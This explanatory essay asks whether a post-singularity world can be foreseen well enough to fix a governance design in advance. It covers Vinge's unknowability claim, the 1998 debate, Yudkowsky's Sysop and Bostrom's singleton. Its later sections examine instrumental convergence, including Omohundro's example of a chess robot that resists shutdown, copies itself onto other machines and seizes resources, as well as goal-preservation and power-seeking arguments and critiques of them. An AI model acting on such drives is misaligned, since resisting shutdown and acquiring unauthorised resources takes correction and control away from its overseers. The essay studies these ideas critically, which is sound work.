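# Can a singularity be understood well enough in advance to commit to a design for governing what follows?

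## What a singularity is, and what designing a government for afterwards would mean

A technological singularity is a hypothetical transition to a world in which minds more capable than human ones shape events. In most versions those minds are artificial intelligences. Law, property, war and government all rest on human beings, and the organisations they form, being the most capable agents around, which would no longer be true after a singularity. A few writers have therefore proposed specific arrangements for governing the world that follows. The best-known early proposal, AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario, has one benevolent AI underlying everything that happens in the solar system. Anyone who proposes such an arrangement has to claim some knowledge of a world that does not exist yet, and people disagree sharply about how much anyone can know about it.

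### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

The central idea came from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than any human engineer could, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Later writers mostly call his machine a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks.

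Good's argument gives a reason to expect each machine to improve on the last, but not to expect the improvements to be large or quick. Yudkowsky, writing on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research organisation he helped to found, compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. On the strong version of the claim, each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Good's argument is compatible with an average above or below one, and the difference matters a great deal. Suppose an AI system begins by making 100 improvements to its own design. If each leads to 0.9 more, the next round brings 90, the one after that 81, and the process stops after about 1,000 improvements in all. If each leads to 1.1 more, then fifty rounds later a single round brings over 11,000.

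The name "singularity" comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium, argued from an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because each variant has to be tried out in the real world. Humans can imagine what would happen instead, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines running such simulations much faster still would differ from us as radically as we differ from the lower animals. He expected the change to follow within months or even days of the first such machine, but admitted that he could offer only analogies for what would happen then.

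Vinge also turned Good's prediction about technology into a problem about government. He noticed that Good's ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge thought Good had passed over the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

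We can't conclude much from either man's forecasts. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast could still prove right.

The word "singularity" is older than Vinge's talk. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technological progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Hardly anyone who uses the term believes that some quantity must go to infinity. But Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, complains that the word's mathematical sound leads people to assume this and then dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

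### Three claims under one word

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a 1998 collection of comments edited by the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that "singularity" was being used for at least three separate claims: that technological change will become extremely rapid, that superintelligence will come to exist, and that nobody can predict beforehand what the world will be like afterwards. Vinge seemed to hold all three, but a person can accept any of them and reject the others. Sandberg later collected nine meanings of the term from the literature, found much the same main groups among them, and credited Bostrom with identifying these first.

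*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, contains a thought experiment that isolates the claim about speed. It compresses everything people discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 into the ten years after 1925. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. The scenario includes no superintelligence, and nothing in it would surprise a reader who knows the century's history. Yet government would work much worse, because human deliberation would not have sped up along with the technology. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the 1962 negotiations, wrote afterwards that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been different and riskier.

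Conversely, a superintelligence could exist without an explosion. A machine might outperform every human at every cognitive task but need scarce chips and slow laboratory experiments to improve itself, so that the next notable advance takes a decade. Writers on the subject use *takeoff* for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and in this example the takeoff is slow. Sandberg adds that a takeoff may be local, with one small group getting far ahead of everyone else, or global, with the whole economy advancing together.

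The three claims affect the design of a government in different ways. The speed of change determines how long people would have to notice and repair a mistake. If superintelligence exists, the rules must bind agents who can outthink whoever wrote them. And if the aftermath is truly unpredictable, a designer cannot tell a good arrangement from a disastrous one, so there is no point in starting. Bostrom took the first two claims seriously but doubted the third. Vinge's considered position was milder than his reputation. In a reply that Hanson forwarded to a mailing list (*Singularity: Vinge responds*, 1998), Vinge claimed only that progress under superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, and said he enjoyed speculating about what came next.

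### One power or many

Any design for governing after a singularity has to take a position on how many independent powers there will be. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) supplied the standard term for one extreme. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain. The agency need not be a machine. Suppose every state signed a treaty that gave a joint inspectorate the means to stop any of them from building a forbidden weapon and to defeat any attempt to abolish the inspectorate. If the inspectorate also controlled the other major features of the world, the resulting order would be a singleton headed by human officials.

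The definition specifies very little about what life inside a singleton would be like. In an earlier version, Bostrom (1998), in *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, described a singleton as a power with no external competition, constrained only by physics and its own standards, and remarked that it could keep up a tooth-and-claw struggle internally if it wanted one. Two months later Bostrom (1998) added that it could contain many independent minds, and that the idea implied no particular goals and had more to do with avoiding waste on a global scale. His example was a race to colonise space in which rival colonisers burn up resources that all of them could have used, because each fears that the others will get there first. A singleton would have no rivals and so no reason to race. Among the goals it might adopt, Bostrom mentioned letting humans and their successors pursue their own aims without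 coercion, which comes close to what Yudkowsky proposed a few years later.

The alternative is a multipolar order, in which several independent powers persist and none can overrule all the others. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, takes his example from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most people in the novel are software and live in "polises", communities of perhaps trillions of minds on a computer a few metres across. Each polis has its own operating system, and the polises form a loose coalition that nobody rules. Yudkowsky does not think such a world would last, but he imagines how it might arise from ours. Each AI that reaches superhuman ability becomes the operating system of one polis, and everybody moves to the polis whose idea of benevolence they like best.

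### What a Sysop would do

*Sysop* is short for system operator, the person who runs a computer system for its other users. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a superintelligence becomes the operating system of the solar system, and later of all the space that humans reach. Whatever anyone does with matter or computing power goes through it, much as a program on a laptop needs the operating system's permission to write to the disk. The Sysop allows almost everything. People could do as they pleased with any mass they controlled, but someone who tried to make it into a laser and point it at a neighbour's house would get an error message. (Yudkowsky calls his own picture "incredibly anthropomorphic" and does not expect the reality to look like it.) Someone who built a private simulated world could set its rules, but the Sysop would step in if he created a conscious being there to abuse it. People who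 preferred to remain biological could stay on Earth and, with luck, never notice the Sysop. Yudkowsky leaves the decision to create a Sysop to what he calls the Transition Guide, the first successfully benevolent AI of superhuman ability, rather than to human programmers. The Transition Guide might conclude that a Sysop is not a good idea.

### Committing in advance

A design commitment is a decision made now that fixes some feature of later governance and is hard or impossible to undo. For example, the central rule of the Sysop Scenario is that no one may coerce anyone else. An AI company could publish this as a principle that its systems will uphold, then drop it next year with some embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some customers. Governments could put the same rule into a treaty, which is harder to leave because a state that withdraws has to consider how the other parties will respond.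 Or programmers could write the rule into the first superintelligence. If that system then grew strong enough to block every rival and kept acting on the rule as written, nobody outside it could remove the rule.

Rules in code can also be modest. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* includes one for an AI that is improving itself while its programmers are not watching. After 50,000 unobserved improvements, the AI stops pursuing growth for its own sake and calls the programmers. At 51,000, it goes into stasis until they arrive. This rule concerns only the pace of self-improvement, and the programmers can revise it when they return. A rule in the same code about who holds power after the singularity might outlast everyone who had a say in it.

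In 1998 Bostrom asked why anything should be decided before a singularity, partly in answer to Yudkowsky, who then thought the aftermath could take care of itself. Bostrom answered that several different futures may be possible after a singularity, and that human choices made before it might determine which one comes about. Vinge made a similar point by comparing a singularity to an avalanche, which small things can set off. People are free to choose the first push, he said, but "it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge really is".

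Futurists had that exchange on mailing lists in the 1990s. It now has a wider audience because AI that does research has become a practical prospect. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. They conclude that some measures, including agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion begins.

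It is easy to confuse two questions: what anyone can know beforehand about an intelligence explosion and the world after it, and how much of that knowledge a given commitment would require. Someone who is right that the future is obscure may still have no objection to a principle that a company can withdraw, while even someone who is right that a good deal is foreseeable may not know enough to justify a rule that nobody can ever change.

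Property is a small example of how the two questions are connected. Yudkowsky supposes that each of the six billion people then alive receives an equal share of the solar system. A seemingly fair rule that divided everything afresh whenever a new person came into being would let a mind that runs on a computer gain property by copying itself. If one person and all their copies kept copying themselves, then after 33 doublings there would be more than eight billion of that person, and together they would own over half of everything. Yudkowsky remarks that if everyone did this, humanity might clone itself into poverty within three subjective seconds of the singularity. He proposes dividing the solar system only once, tracking ownership from then on, and requiring anyone who creates a new citizen to give that citizen enough computing power to live on.

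He notes that the difficulty goes back to Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. People found this flaw and a plausible repair by thinking about a technology that nobody had, which is some evidence that this kind of knowledge is available in advance. But the repair assumes that citizens can be counted. If minds can merge or share half their parts, it is not obvious how many living allowances are due, and an unchangeable rule would have to get that right the first time.

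## Is the time after a singularity unknowable?

Yudkowsky's rule for dividing up the solar system is worth arguing about only if people can learn something beforehand about life after a singularity. Vinge sometimes thought they could not. In the 1993 talk, he said that science-fiction writers who extrapolated technology as carefully as they could ran into an "opaque wall across the future". In a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's database of old predictions, he said he used the word "singularity" because things beyond that point are "completely unknowable". He also compared humans trying to understand posthumans, his word for the minds that come after ours, with goldfish trying to understand humans.

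### Why a smarter mind might be unpredictable

Some people argue that we can't predict the world after a singularity because minds smarter than ours will shape it, and predicting what a mind will do requires being at least as smart as that mind. Yudkowsky, writing on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute blog, called these people the Event Horizon school. He illustrated their argument with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997: to know where Deep Blue will move, you must play chess at its level. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, calls their conclusion the event horizon thesis, after the boundary of a black hole, which nobody outside can see past.

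Yudkowsky separated this strong claim from a weaker one that the same people hold, that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future far weirder than most science fiction. Someone could accept the weaker claim and still make forecasts.

The LessWrong entry gives an informal proof of the strong claim. If you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you could do the same things yourself, so you would be a superintelligence, and you aren't one. This is quite convincing in chess, where anyone who could name each of Deep Blue's moves in time could play as well as Deep Blue. But the proof only rules out always predicting the exact move. A club player who predicts that Deep Blue will castle within the first fifteen moves will usually be right, but that won't make him any better at chess.

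Vinge's own reasons had more to do with what the new minds would be like than with chess. He distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human sort of mind running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, a different sort of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind running at enormous speed would arrive at even one human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge pieces of themselves, exchange thoughts at far higher bandwidth than speech, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem at hand. He thought that even the ideas of good and evil belong to a world of separate, unchanging minds with limited communication between them.

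This should worry a designer of governments more than the argument about Deep Blue, because laws apply to persons. A rule that nobody may coerce anybody else is clear until minds can merge, as Vinge imagines. Two minds might agree to merge for an afternoon, and halfway through, the part that used to be one of them might want to leave while the rest wants to continue. It isn't obvious whether holding that part back is coercion or just an ordinary case of one mind having conflicting wishes.

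Yet Vinge listed particular features of the posthuman world beyond his opaque wall and drew conclusions about ethics from them. He also recommended thinking about strong superhumanity as the way to get our best guesses about that world, which assumes that some guesses are better than others.

### Four things "unknowable" could mean

Suppose someone asks whether people will still use money fifty years after a singularity, and is told "we can't know". This could mean that nobody can give a definite yes or no, or that nobody can even say whether it is likely. It could also mean that if a visitor from that time explained what had replaced money, we wouldn't understand the explanation, or that we would understand it but still have no sense of what it was like to live that way.

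People can lack any one of these kinds of knowledge and still have the others. They can work out the odds in a fair lottery without knowing which ticket will win. Patients can know that a drug usually works without understanding its chemistry. Someone who has never had children can predict quite accurately what a baby will do to a friend's week and still have little idea what having one is like.

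The lack of a definite forecast shouldn't trouble a designer much, since people have always written constitutions without knowing who would win office under them. The dispute about Vinge's claim is about likelihoods and understanding, and to a lesser extent about feeling.

### The replies of 1998

In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people, including I. J. Good, to criticise Vinge's concept of the singularity. Thirteen sent comments, and Vinge answered each one. He remarked that most of his earlier critics had doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human, while these critics mostly accepted that it was possible and attacked the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

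Bostrom pointed out that calling the world after a singularity unpredictable means that nobody could find out what it will be like, not just that we know little about it now. If so, he argued, nobody has a reason to try to make a singularity go well. This does not prove the claim false, since someone could accept it and give up on trying to influence the outcome. But it suggests that hardly anyone believes it, including Vinge, who compared a singularity to an avalanche but thought people could choose the first push.

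Bostrom's argument is also a problem for people who cite unpredictability as a reason to leave the future undesigned. If we know nothing about what a Sysop would lead to, we also know nothing about what would happen without one, so we have no reason to think waiting is safer than building one tomorrow.

Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, proposed that an event is predictable if we can assign unequal probabilities to its possible outcomes. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. Ruling out a possibility also counts as prediction, and Nielsen thought that physics and computer science already rule some out. By his definition, the world after a singularity is unpredictable only if every future we can describe seems equally likely.

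Mitchell Porter, another contributor, did something like that as a joke near the end of the two-week debate on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He announced that he had discovered what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. He reported that a superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible to humans and would not raise them to its own level, but that whether it would leave them alone "remains uncertain".

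Nielsen's standard is easy to meet, perhaps too easy. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that some rule will suit the world after a singularity. If it does, people gain one unit of whatever they care about. If it doesn't, and nobody can ever remove it, they lose nine. The expected result is 0.6 minus 3.6, a loss of three units, and the designer would have to be 90 per cent sure just to break even. If people can instead drop the rule once they see it failing, and so lose only half a unit, the expected result is a gain of 0.4. A 60 per cent chance is therefore enough to justify the removable rule but far too low to justify the permanent one.

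Nielsen also did not know whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve after such a change, which is what a designer most needs to forecast. His reason was that people had forecast these institutions badly in the twentieth century, even though they lived in the society they were forecasting.

Hanson's own comment argued that the goldfish comparison wrongly ranks all creatures on a single scale of intelligence, where each can understand only those at or below its own level. In his view, goldfish can't understand us because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas humans can. Language, logic and computing all show a sharp difference between systems that can express almost anything and systems that can express very little. New minds might require concepts we don't have yet, but Hanson saw little reason to think we couldn't develop them ourselves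 or have them explained to us. People had learned a lot about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought. One person's memory isn't the limit either, since groups already manage systems that no member understands alone. He therefore thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than stopping at a wall.

Damien Sullivan defended a similar position using an idea from the theory of computation. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, and a person with pencil and paper can imitate one. On this view, a superintelligence differs from us in speed and memory, as a new computer differs from an old one, and not in kind, as a computer differs from a wristwatch. Sullivan said he had seen nothing to suggest that minds could stand as far above us as we stand above a wristwatch,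 and that believing in such minds was a matter of faith.

Needing extra time and memory is a large concession, though. Vinge imagined a mind that runs a million times faster than a human one, so one day of its thinking would equal about 2,700 years of ours. People could follow any single step, but they wouldn't live long enough to follow even a morning's thinking. They would have to rely on a summary, presumably written by the superintelligence. Hanson's argument leaves a similar gap for designers. He may well be right that somebody could explain the posthuman world to us, but nobody can now explain it to the people designing its government. His argument is a good answer to the goldfish comparison, but it doesn't help designers predict what that world will be like.

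On the mailing list, the programmer Hal Finney argued that we might predict some simple aspects of how posthumans behave while missing nearly everything about their inner lives. He was responding to the claim that posthumans will be to us as we are to insects, which understand nothing about us. Finney replied that insects understand nothing about anything, so the comparison should be with what they can do. A butterfly's instincts amount to a rough model of its surroundings, in which a human is a large animal to avoid. The model works, since some humans do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have benefited greatly from humans.

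This argument is persuasive up to a point. But butterflies evolved their caution over a very long time, as incautious ones died, and humans will have no comparable practice with superintelligences. A butterfly also can't foresee the human actions that matter most to it. It can dodge a net, but it doesn't know when somebody is about to turn the meadow into a car park. If we understood posthumans only that well, we might get by from day to day but be wrong about the large decisions, which are the ones a system of government exists to control.

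Bostrom was willing to accept much of Vinge's view about what life would feel like. Suppose we knew that the first superintelligence would try to create as much pleasure as possible. We could predict that it would gradually rearrange matter into whatever structures contain the most pleasure. We might not be able to work out what those structures were or imagine such extreme bliss. In that sense, Bostrom said, posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. We would still have predicted the most important fact about their world.

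Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who contributed to the symposium, quoted Sandberg's complaint that many discussions simply stop at "we cannot predict anything", much as religious believers stop at the will of God. Hanson made the same complaint and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded others for trying to analyse what comes after a singularity. This is no evidence against the claim that the aftermath is unknowable, since a claim can be bad for discussion and still be true. But it may help explain why the claim had received little scrutiny in five years.

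### Yudkowsky's dissent

Yudkowsky, then the most ardent advocate of a singularity in the group, took the other side. He answered the question of what life would be like afterwards with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. He argued that our expectations about life come from evolution, everyday physics and the game theory of mortal creatures, and that superintelligence would sweep away all of them. He proposed that anyone who wanted to argue about the aftermath must be able to program their argument into an AI that begins with no assumptions.

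It's a useful test, and many political arguments fail it. For example, the claim that whoever holds supreme power will come to abuse it is based on long experience of human rulers, who are descended from animals that competed for status. Anyone applying that claim to a Sysop would first have to explain how a machine with a different history comes to have the same weakness. There may be such an explanation, but we can't get it from our experience of human rulers.

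Yudkowsky broke his own rule in the same comment by predicting that superintelligent minds would be better than we are at working out what is truly good and more likely to act on it. He admitted that this assumes there are moral truths to find, and that if there are none he "could be suicidally wrong". Bostrom, in the same collection, thought that intelligence does not make a mind adopt worthy goals, and that a superintelligence could devote itself to turning the universe into park benches if somebody built it to want that. Both men therefore held fairly definite views about what superintelligences would want, though they disagreed. On Yudkowsky's view humans hardly needed to design anything, whereas on Bostrom's a great deal depended on whoever built the first superintelligence. By 2001 Yudkowsky himself was writing at length about how programmers could give an AI benevolent goals.

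### What Vinge kept

Vinge partly conceded under this questioning and returned to his milder claim that progress would become harder to understand. Hanson had argued that a mind with human powers of abstraction could understand higher minds in a general way, and Vinge said he had no "killer argument" in reply. His intuition still favoured the strong version of the claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

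One reason was a new picture of what a superhuman might be. Most of the human mind's activity is unconscious, and the self-aware part may be quite small. A superhuman might have the same arrangement on a larger scale, with an enormous amount of unconscious work beneath a decision-maker not much deeper than a person. It would seem like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. Sullivan, in one of the posts by Finney and colleagues, went further and claimed that such things already exist. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, and the chief executive of a large company bases decisions on more processing than any one mind could do. People still manage to regulate aircraft makers, largely because they can check whether the aircraft crash.

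Vinge also explained that he had liked the word "singularity" because in mathematical models it marks a point where a smooth, simple description fails and a more complicated one is necessary. This is much weaker than saying that nothing past that point can be known. A model in which water's temperature rises steadily with heat fails at the boiling point, but we can still understand the physics of steam. Vinge attached to his replies a short description of a posthuman world, which he called one "possible flavor of unknowability". In it, billions of minds continually merge and separate, and the losers of a contest join the winner's enterprise instead of dying, much as bacteria trade genes and companies buy each other.

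Some people on the mailing list suggested calling the event a horizon instead, because a horizon moves back as you approach it, and people whose intelligence grew along with the technology might always see a little further. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman would see it that way, but he preferred "singularity" for a change large enough to put the person's identity in doubt. He noted that a child includes everything the four-celled embryo was, yet it seems wrong to call the child an improved embryo. Still, he accepted the horizon for people who change along with the technology, which makes unknowability depend on who is looking and when. Someone much closer to the event might see what nobody could see from 1998.

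Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and he granted that we may find it very hard to envision what superhuman AIs and their world would eventually become. Most thoughtful people would say the same about our descendants a billion years from now. He still thought it radical of Vinge to believe that such a change could happen within a few years. Nine days later Hanson gave up with an "O.K. Uncle", having decided that by "unknowable" Vinge meant only that superhumans would bring big changes. Vinge kept to the milder wording. In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Orban recalls a 2008 interview in which Vinge spoke of a future that becomes difficult for us to comprehend.

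### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky later gave the best answer to the argument from Deep Blue. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. He can only guess that either man will play the best move he himself can find, so in any given position his guess is the same for both. So in believing that Kasparov is the better player, he mainly expects Kasparov to win.

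This is stranger than it looks. If Yudkowsky built up his forecast of the game from his forecasts of the moves, he would have to call it even, because he expects the same moves from both players. Yet he would rightly bet on Kasparov. He has information about the result that isn't contained in anything he knows about the moves. A reader's comment on *Belief in Intelligence* explains where it comes from by comparing Kasparov with a pinball machine. If you know the odds that the ball will go left or right at each fork, you know everything about where it will end up. With Kasparov you also need to know that he is trying to win. (Strictly, his true odds of making each move in each position would be enough, but a weaker player doesn't have those.)

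The premise that only an equal can predict a mind is therefore false as it stands. Only an equal can predict the mind's exact choices, but a much weaker observer can sometimes predict their overall result. The LessWrong entry likewise concludes that if we can predict a superintelligence's goals, we can predict that it will probably achieve them, even though we don't know how.

Applied to government, this reasoning seems to strongly support the Sysop Scenario. We can't foresee how a superintelligence would stop one person from hurting another, just as a club player can't foresee Kasparov's endgame. But if we know that it aims to prevent coercion and that nobody can outwit it, we can predict that there will be very little coercion.

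But the prediction depends on knowing the player's aim. Suppose Kasparov has secretly agreed to lose. His skill now makes his defeat almost certain, and someone who knew only how good he was would bet on the wrong player. If you thought there was a 70 per cent chance that he was trying to win, you could be at most about 70 per cent confident that he would. The same limit applies to a superintelligence that nobody can resist. A human government with bad intentions may be too incompetent to do much harm, and one with good intentions often achieves less than it hoped. The more capable the ruler, the more closely the outcome matches its intentions, and the more our uncertainty about the outcome becomes uncertainty about what the ruler wants.

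Unlike "winning" in chess, "coercion" has no exact definition. Two programmers may agree that an AI should prevent coercion but disagree about whether a very persuasive advertisement counts. The AI will reliably enforce whichever definition it has, and we can't tell which one that is from the word alone.

Knowing an agent's aim also doesn't help us predict anything the aim leaves out. We can be confident that Kasparov will win a chess game without knowing whether he will still have his bishops at the end, because he cares about them only as a means of winning. Similarly, if a superintelligence aimed only to prevent coercion, we might correctly predict that there would be little coercion without knowing whether the society it governed would be rich or poor, sociable or lonely. The people living there would care about many such things that the aim leaves out.

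The chess example is also much more helpful for predicting what follows under a singleton than under a multipolar order. Knowing that both players want to win is enough to predict the winner when Kasparov plays someone weaker, but it gives only even odds when he plays an equal. If there were several superintelligences with different aims, each good at frustrating the others, we could know what they all wanted and still not know which would get it. Bostrom suggested that economic reasoning might predict some of their behaviour, but that is a different kind of forecast and has to be justified separately.

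Another difference is that we know Kasparov is good from the many games he has played in public, and a weak player who watched enough of them could learn to put sensible odds on his moves. Suppose he has 30 legal moves, and she gives her five favourites 15 per cent each and the other 25 moves 1 per cent each. She then expects him to play one of those 25 a quarter of the time. If he does so half the time, she has been overconfident. A reader's comment on another chess essay, *Expected Creative Surprises*, gives a way to measure this. The measure is the logarithm of one over the probability she gave to the move he made, minus the average value she expected. Here she expected about 3.7 bits per move and the actual average is about 4.7, so she should spread her probabilities more evenly. After a few hundred moves, her odds would be roughly right. Nobody has watched a superintelligence govern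 a world, so any odds we put on its behaviour have to come from theory or from weaker systems, with no past results to correct them.

Vinge's claim is therefore true if it means that nobody can forecast the posthuman world in detail, but that was never much of an obstacle to committing to a design. He is probably also right that we can't imagine what posthuman life would be like from the inside. This matters for a rule about whether minds may merge permanently, because we have no idea whether merging would be good for them. It doesn't matter for a ban on killing people against their will, which doesn't require much imagination. Nobody in 1998 gave a convincing reason why we couldn't understand the posthuman world if someone explained it to us, as Vinge admitted.

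We can have some usable probabilities about what follows a singularity, but almost none for some of the questions a designer would most like to answer. How close we are to having none depends on whether anyone can know what the most powerful agents will want, how many there will be, and how much harm a mistake would do.

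## What theory can say in advance about a world with superintelligence

Some predictions about the future don't depend on guessing what people will invent. In 1905, a physicist who accepted Einstein's new theory of relativity could not have described the internet, but could have predicted that no future technology would send messages faster than light. Writers on superintelligence have looked for similar predictions in physics, computer science, the theory of rational choice, economics, and the values of whoever builds the first one.

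### Limits from physics and mathematics

Nielsen's first example of a future that science already rules out was faster-than-light signaling. Relativity implies that such signals could carry messages into the past, and we have no reason to think that anybody can send those. So even a superintelligence almost certainly can't signal faster than light. His other example was that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies an unknown quantum state. Two groups of researchers noticed this in 1982, though it follows from elementary facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. So people can hold a correct theory for decades without noticing everything it rules out.

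Another of Nielsen's examples is a computer science problem called Succinct Circuit Value, which is to work out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. A one-page description can specify a circuit with 10<sup>30</sup> gates. A machine evaluating a billion billion gates a second would need over 30,000 years, and a slightly longer description can make the circuit a million times larger. Nielsen said that quantum computers can't solve the problem efficiently either, and he doubted that more exotic computers would.

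Even within the solar system, the speed of light would limit how centralized a government could be. Suppose a Sysop ran on a single computer near the Sun and had to approve every use of matter as far out as Neptune. A request from Neptune would take about four hours to arrive, and the answer would take another four to get back. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours, that would be like waiting more than 900 years. The Sysop would need local copies with the authority to make decisions. If it spread to other stars, it would take years to find out whether a distant copy still followed the same rules. So we can already say that a large Sysop would have to be many separate decision-makers, and that it would only work if their goals stayed the same.

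All this assumes that current physics is roughly right, which is about the safest assumption anyone makes in this subject. But most of the limits have little bearing on the questions a designer cares about, and Nielsen himself conceded that they were arguably not so interesting. We can't tell from them, for example, whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage. Since nothing travels faster than light, a target gets no warning of a laser beam, which helps the attacker. But an attacker firing at a spaceship five light-minutes away sees where it was five minutes ago and has to guess where it will be in another five, and ten minutes is plenty of time to dodge. Still, a limit can rule out a design without identifying the right one, as the speed of light rules out the single computer near the Sun.

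### Goals that many agents would share

A designer also wants to know what a superintelligence would try to do. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that we can partly predict this without knowing what it was built for. In his example, a robot that only plays chess would resist being switched off, even though nobody programmed it to, because it can't win games once it's off. It would also try to break into other machines, copy itself onto them and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro called such tendencies drives and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteracted them. His argument assumes that an intelligent system takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal, as he explained in *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009).

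Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its standard form, under the name of instrumental convergence. An agent with almost any final goal has reason to stay in existence, keep that goal, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources, because all of these make success more likely. Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because an agent can have good reasons to do something without a drive to do it, as most people do when they fill in a tax return. Even a modest goal may not limit how much the agent does. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could use spare resources to repeatedly check that it had really made 32. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the machine would continue as long as it had no better use for the resources and checking didn't interfere with anything else it valued.

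This holds for some goals and not for others. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources would only delay the milk. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If it means making success more probable, the paperclip machine gains almost nothing from its thousandth check, and a very small drawback would be enough to stop it from checking again.

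For someone who wants to write a permanent rule into a machine, the most important item on Bostrom's list is keeping the goal, since a Sysop whose goals drifted would eventually enforce some other rule. Bostrom noted exceptions. For example, an agent whose goals others can inspect might adopt the goal of honouring its promises so that they will make deals with it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, goes further and argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals at all, because an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it and so isn't neglecting any of its goals.

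That may well be right about what counts as irrational, but a designer needs to predict what an agent will do. When an agent decides on Monday whether to let someone change its goals on Tuesday, it decides by Monday's goals, which will usually count against the change. Gallow supports this with a calculation. He assumes that we know nothing about a superintelligence's desires, treats them as if drawn at random, and asks which choices they would make rational. He finds a bias towards keeping those desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but none towards survival, self-improvement or resources.

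Gallow also objects to the step from "power would be useful to this agent" to "this agent will seek power". Being a billionaire might help him with his projects, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he would rather have the time. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that most people who do seek some power stop far short of catastrophe. He hopes to receive a salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank, and like most people he finds world domination unappealing. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nations, which seek power without obliterating all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about people in other countries. Anyone arguing from convergence to disaster has to show that many superintelligences would want power so much that they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get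 it.

### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to support convergence mathematically. The best-known theorem comes from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified case, an agent can either accept shutdown or enter a room with nine states and spend the rest of time in whichever it likes best. If we know nothing about the agent's preferences, each of the ten possible final states is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a nine in ten chance that it avoids shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If we shuffle any set of rewards among the states in every possible way, then under certain conditions at least as many of the shuffles favour the act that keeps more options open as favour the alternative.

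Thorstad answers by replacing the shutdown state with a closed network of, say, ninety states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can never leave, and in every state it harmlessly counts sheep. By the same reasoning, the agent now has a ten in eleven chance of entering Dreamland. If AI systems behaved like this, we could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. If they don't, because any sensible agent would see that counting one sheep is much like counting another, then the number of states is not a good guide to whether an agent would accept shutdown.

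Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about the values an agent will have by considering the ways its values could be shuffled among its options. He could help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If his values were shuffled among these four acts, three quarters of the arrangements would make him a criminal. But he is decent partly because of his upbringing, not by chance, and he expects training to shape a superintelligence's values in a similar way.

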